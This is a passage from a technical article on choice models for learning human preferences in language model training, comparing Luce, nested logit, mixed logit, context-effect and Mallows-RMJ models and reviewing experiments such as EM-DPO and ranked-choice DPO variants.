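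Suppose A and its near-copy A2 each have weight 3 and form one group, while B has weight 2 and is in a group by itself. When people choose among all three, B gets 25% of the choices if λ is 1, 32% if λ is 0.5 and 40% if λ is near 0. In a direct comparison, A beats B 60% of the time whatever λ is, because only one member of each group is available.

To estimate λ, the developer needs to know the groups and to have choices from different sets. If picks from a single fixed set split 30, 30 and 40 among A, A2 and B, they fit λ = 1 with weights 3, 3 and 4, which predicts that B beats A 57% of the time. They also fit λ near 0 with weights 3, 3 and 2, which predicts that A beats B 60% of the time. Direct comparisons alone can determine λ only if the similar answers differ in quality, because nested logit magnifies score differences within a group. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and A2 ties with B, the Bradley-Terry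 model predicts that A beats A2 by 2 to 1, whereas nested logit with λ = 0.5 predicts 4 to 1.

The formula takes little computation because it contains only sums and powers. Choosing the groups is harder because an answer may resemble one rival in length and another in tone, but in this model it can belong to only one group.

### Allowing for several kinds of people

*Mixed logit* assumes that each person follows the Luce model but that people have different weights. If a share p_t of people belong to type t and give answer i the weight w_ti, the probability that a random person picks i from the set S is:

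P(i) = the sum over types of p_t × w_ti / (the sum of w_tj over all j in S)

A version without distinct types describes each answer by a list of features x_i and each person by a list of tastes β, which says how much that person values each feature. Averaging over the distribution f of tastes gives:

P(i) = ∫ exp(β·x_i) / (the sum of exp(β·x_j) over S) × f(β) dβ

A mixture of Luce choosers with enough types can come as close as desired to any random utility model. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) cites the proof of this as covering any choice model, but it does not extend that far. Every mixture of Luce choosers obeys regularity, so none can reproduce a decoy that makes people more likely to pick another option.

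This flexibility requires more data and computation. The integral has no simple formula, so programs usually estimate it by averaging the softmax over many random draws of β. With distinct types, the developer must fit separate scores for each type and decide how many types to allow.

### Why pairs can hide opposed tastes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that one direct comparison per person can't identify the distribution of tastes, however many people take part. Suppose half the people have tastes β and the other half have exactly opposite tastes, −β. If z is the difference between two answers' scores for the first group, it is −z for the second, and the first answer wins with probability:

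0.5 × σ(z) + 0.5 × σ(−z) = 0.5

This holds for every pair of answers and every β, so strong and weak tastes produce the same data.

Unequal groups can be just as hard to distinguish. If 70% of people have tastes β and 30% have −β, the first answer wins with probability 0.3 + 0.4σ(z). The probability is the same if 40% have tastes β and the other 60% choose at random, because in the first population the 30% with tastes −β cancel out an equal number with tastes β.

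A third answer can reveal the difference. Place A, B and C on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and suppose half the people have taste b for moving right along the line and half have taste −b. Direct comparisons stay at 50 to 50, but B's share of the three-way choices is:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^b + e^(−b))

B gets 33% when b is 0, 24% when b is 1 and 12% when b is 2. As b grows, the population turns into the one in which everyone ranks B second.

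Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and others from 2012 that extends this idea to whole distributions of tastes. One choice per person is enough, given unlimited people, under these conditions:

- Each choice set has at least three answers.
- Each person follows the Luce model, with scores that are weighted sums of known features.
- The features vary freely over a range that includes zero.
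- A person's tastes don't affect which answers that person sees.
- The distribution of tastes has no extremely heavy tails, so that its averages, variances and higher moments determine it.

The theorem relies heavily on the second condition. For one fixed set of three answers, a population with all six rankings in equal numbers gives each answer the same share of picks as a population in which everyone chooses at random. Under the theorem, telling such populations apart requires comparing many different sets and assuming that each person's noise follows the Luce model. The fourth condition fails in the later turns of PRISM conversations.

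Asking the same person several times is another remedy, and it works with pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied direct comparisons from one person identify that person's tastes, but the number required grows with the number of features. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use repeats of the same question to measure lasting disagreement. Let τ be the variance between people in their average answer, where one option counts as +1 and the other as −1. Then:

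τ/2 = (how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer)

If half of people always prefer A to C and the other half always prefer C to A, two different people disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves when asked again, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, disagreement between people and self-contradiction each happen half the time, so τ is 0. People who remember and repeat their first answer would make τ look too large. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that a 50-50 split may include people who have no preference, and that only an option to abstain would reveal them. Forcing people to choose one of four answers creates the same problem.

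Even repeated comparisons from each person can fail to show how the answers rank by average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that give identical results over a given number of repeated comparisons per person but rank the answers in opposite orders by average value. Anonymous preferences make the problem harder, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward cannot be learned from them.

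### A test with simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues based a training method, EM-DPO, on their theory. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of person. It estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type from how well each copy predicts that person's choices. It then retrains every copy on all the choices, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. When people choose among three or more answers, it uses the softmax over the whole set.

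The main test used 990 phrases, each scored on one of five personality traits, and simulated people who each had one of three personalities. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality, based on Mistral 7B, ranked the preferred phrase above the other.

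| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the gains are modest and accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about three percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Some of the gain could also come from the extra evidence in each choice, since a choice from three carries about a third more evidence than a choice from two when the options are equally good. The researchers did not convert the three-way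 choices into pairs, so the experiment compares two ways of collecting data and doesn't measure what the conversion loses.

The method also needs a lot of memory, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of types. The result can depend on how the program first assigns people to types.

### Letting the set change the scores

Some models let an answer's score depend directly on what else is on show. The one that *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* tests against IIA can be written with a number u_ij for the effect of answer j on answer i:

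score of i in set S = the sum of u_ij over every other answer j in S

The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In a direct comparison, only the difference u_ij − u_ji matters, so pairs leave half of the effects undetermined. With 20 answers, there are 380 effects to estimate but only 190 possible pairs. The developer needs choices from many overlapping sets, or features that let the model share effects between similar answers.

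This model can also reproduce the compromise example. Suppose A and C each raise the other's score by 3 and all other effects are zero. Every direct comparison is a tie, but when all three answers are offered, A gets 49% of the picks, B gets 2% and C gets 49%. Here everyone has the same tastes, and the split comes from how the available answers affect each other's scores. Anonymous choices among these answers would barely distinguish this explanation from one based on fixed camps, but repeated choices by the same people would, because members of a fixed camp would keep picking the same answer.

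A simpler approach assumes that people share one ordering of the answers and pick by position within the set. In *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017), the person picks the answer in position ℓ with fixed probability π_ℓ, so a preference for the middle of three answers would appear as a large π_2. With two answers, the model reduces to a comparison that is correct with probability p. Learning the probabilities for sets of three requires repeated choices from every set of three within a group of four.

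The *Mallows-RMJ* model, which *Beyond Pairwise* adapts to language models, makes these probabilities shrink by a constant factor φ at each step down the ordering:

P(i) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1))

Here d is the number of answers in the set that rank above i. With φ = 0.5, the better of any two answers wins a direct comparison by 2 to 1. In a set of three, the odds of choosing the best over the worst are 4 to 1, so converted labels would make the preference look stronger than it is in a direct comparison. The model needs little data because it has only one ordering and one φ per prompt, but it can't represent one answer being far better than the next and another only slightly better.

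### Ranked-choice training

*Beyond Pairwise* describes a general way to use such models without a separate reward model. The developer takes any choice model with a manageable likelihood, uses DPO's score as the answer's score, and trains the language model to maximize the probability of the observed choices. The method covers choices of a single best answer and rankings of the top few.

In the main experiment, the researchers sampled five answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each prompt in UltraFeedback, and a reward model supplied the preferences. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. All figures are win rates in percent. AlpacaEval also has a version that adjusts for length, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems.

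| Loss | Preference data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO | Top two of five, split into pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Softmax | Top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
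| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

With the top two answers as data, the softmax loss beat split pairs by 6 to 12 points, although both assume IIA. Zhao and colleagues found almost no gap. The split pairs also did worse than a single pair on all four measures. Lost information can't easily explain that result, so the training settings may have suited the split pairs badly.

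The Mallows-RMJ results do not seem to come from abandoning IIA either. On three of the four measures, most of the improvement over DPO appears with only one pair per prompt, where there is no third answer to affect the choice. Moving from one pair to the best of five adds 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.3 on UltraFeedback, and slightly lowers the other two figures. The reward model also scores each answer separately, so its choices contain no set effects or differences between people for a richer model to capture.

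The Mallows-RMJ loss for a single pick is a sum over the k-1 pairs. Each pair adds a multiple of σ(score of the rejected answer − score of the chosen one), so its contribution is bounded, whereas the logistic loss is not. *Beyond Pairwise* suggests that relying on order alone makes the model robust to noisy preferences. A developer could compute the Mallows-RMJ loss from converted labels, even without choice identifiers, given an estimate of φ for each prompt.

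Longer rankings brought no further benefit. Asking for the top one, two, three or four of five answers gave AlpacaEval win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Increasing the set from two answers to five raised training time from 2.3 to 3.5 hours.

### The case for direct comparisons

Direct comparisons avoid many of these difficulties because the person weighs only two answers, and no third answer can shift the odds between them. Xu and colleagues criticise IIA but accept that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs.

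For some purposes, direct comparisons are also the right data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training language models towards a *maximal lottery*, a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats head to head on average. Computing it requires only the margin by which people prefer each answer to each other answer. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always selects it, and adding copies of a losing answer doesn't change that. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer either of two similar answers, A and A2, to B. Direct comparisons therefore lead to a mixture of A and A2, but the converted labels favour B over each of them by 40 to 30, so the lottery selects B.

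A richer model can also predict less accurately than the Luce model it replaces. Suppose a developer has only the three-way picks from that example, which split 30, 30 and 40, and wants to predict how often A beats B in a direct comparison. The Luce model predicts 43%, but the true figure is 60%. Nested logit with λ = 0.5 predicts 51% if the developer groups A with A2, but 36% if the developer mistakenly groups A2 with B. Both groupings fit the three-way picks exactly, so the developer would need some direct comparisons to tell which is right.
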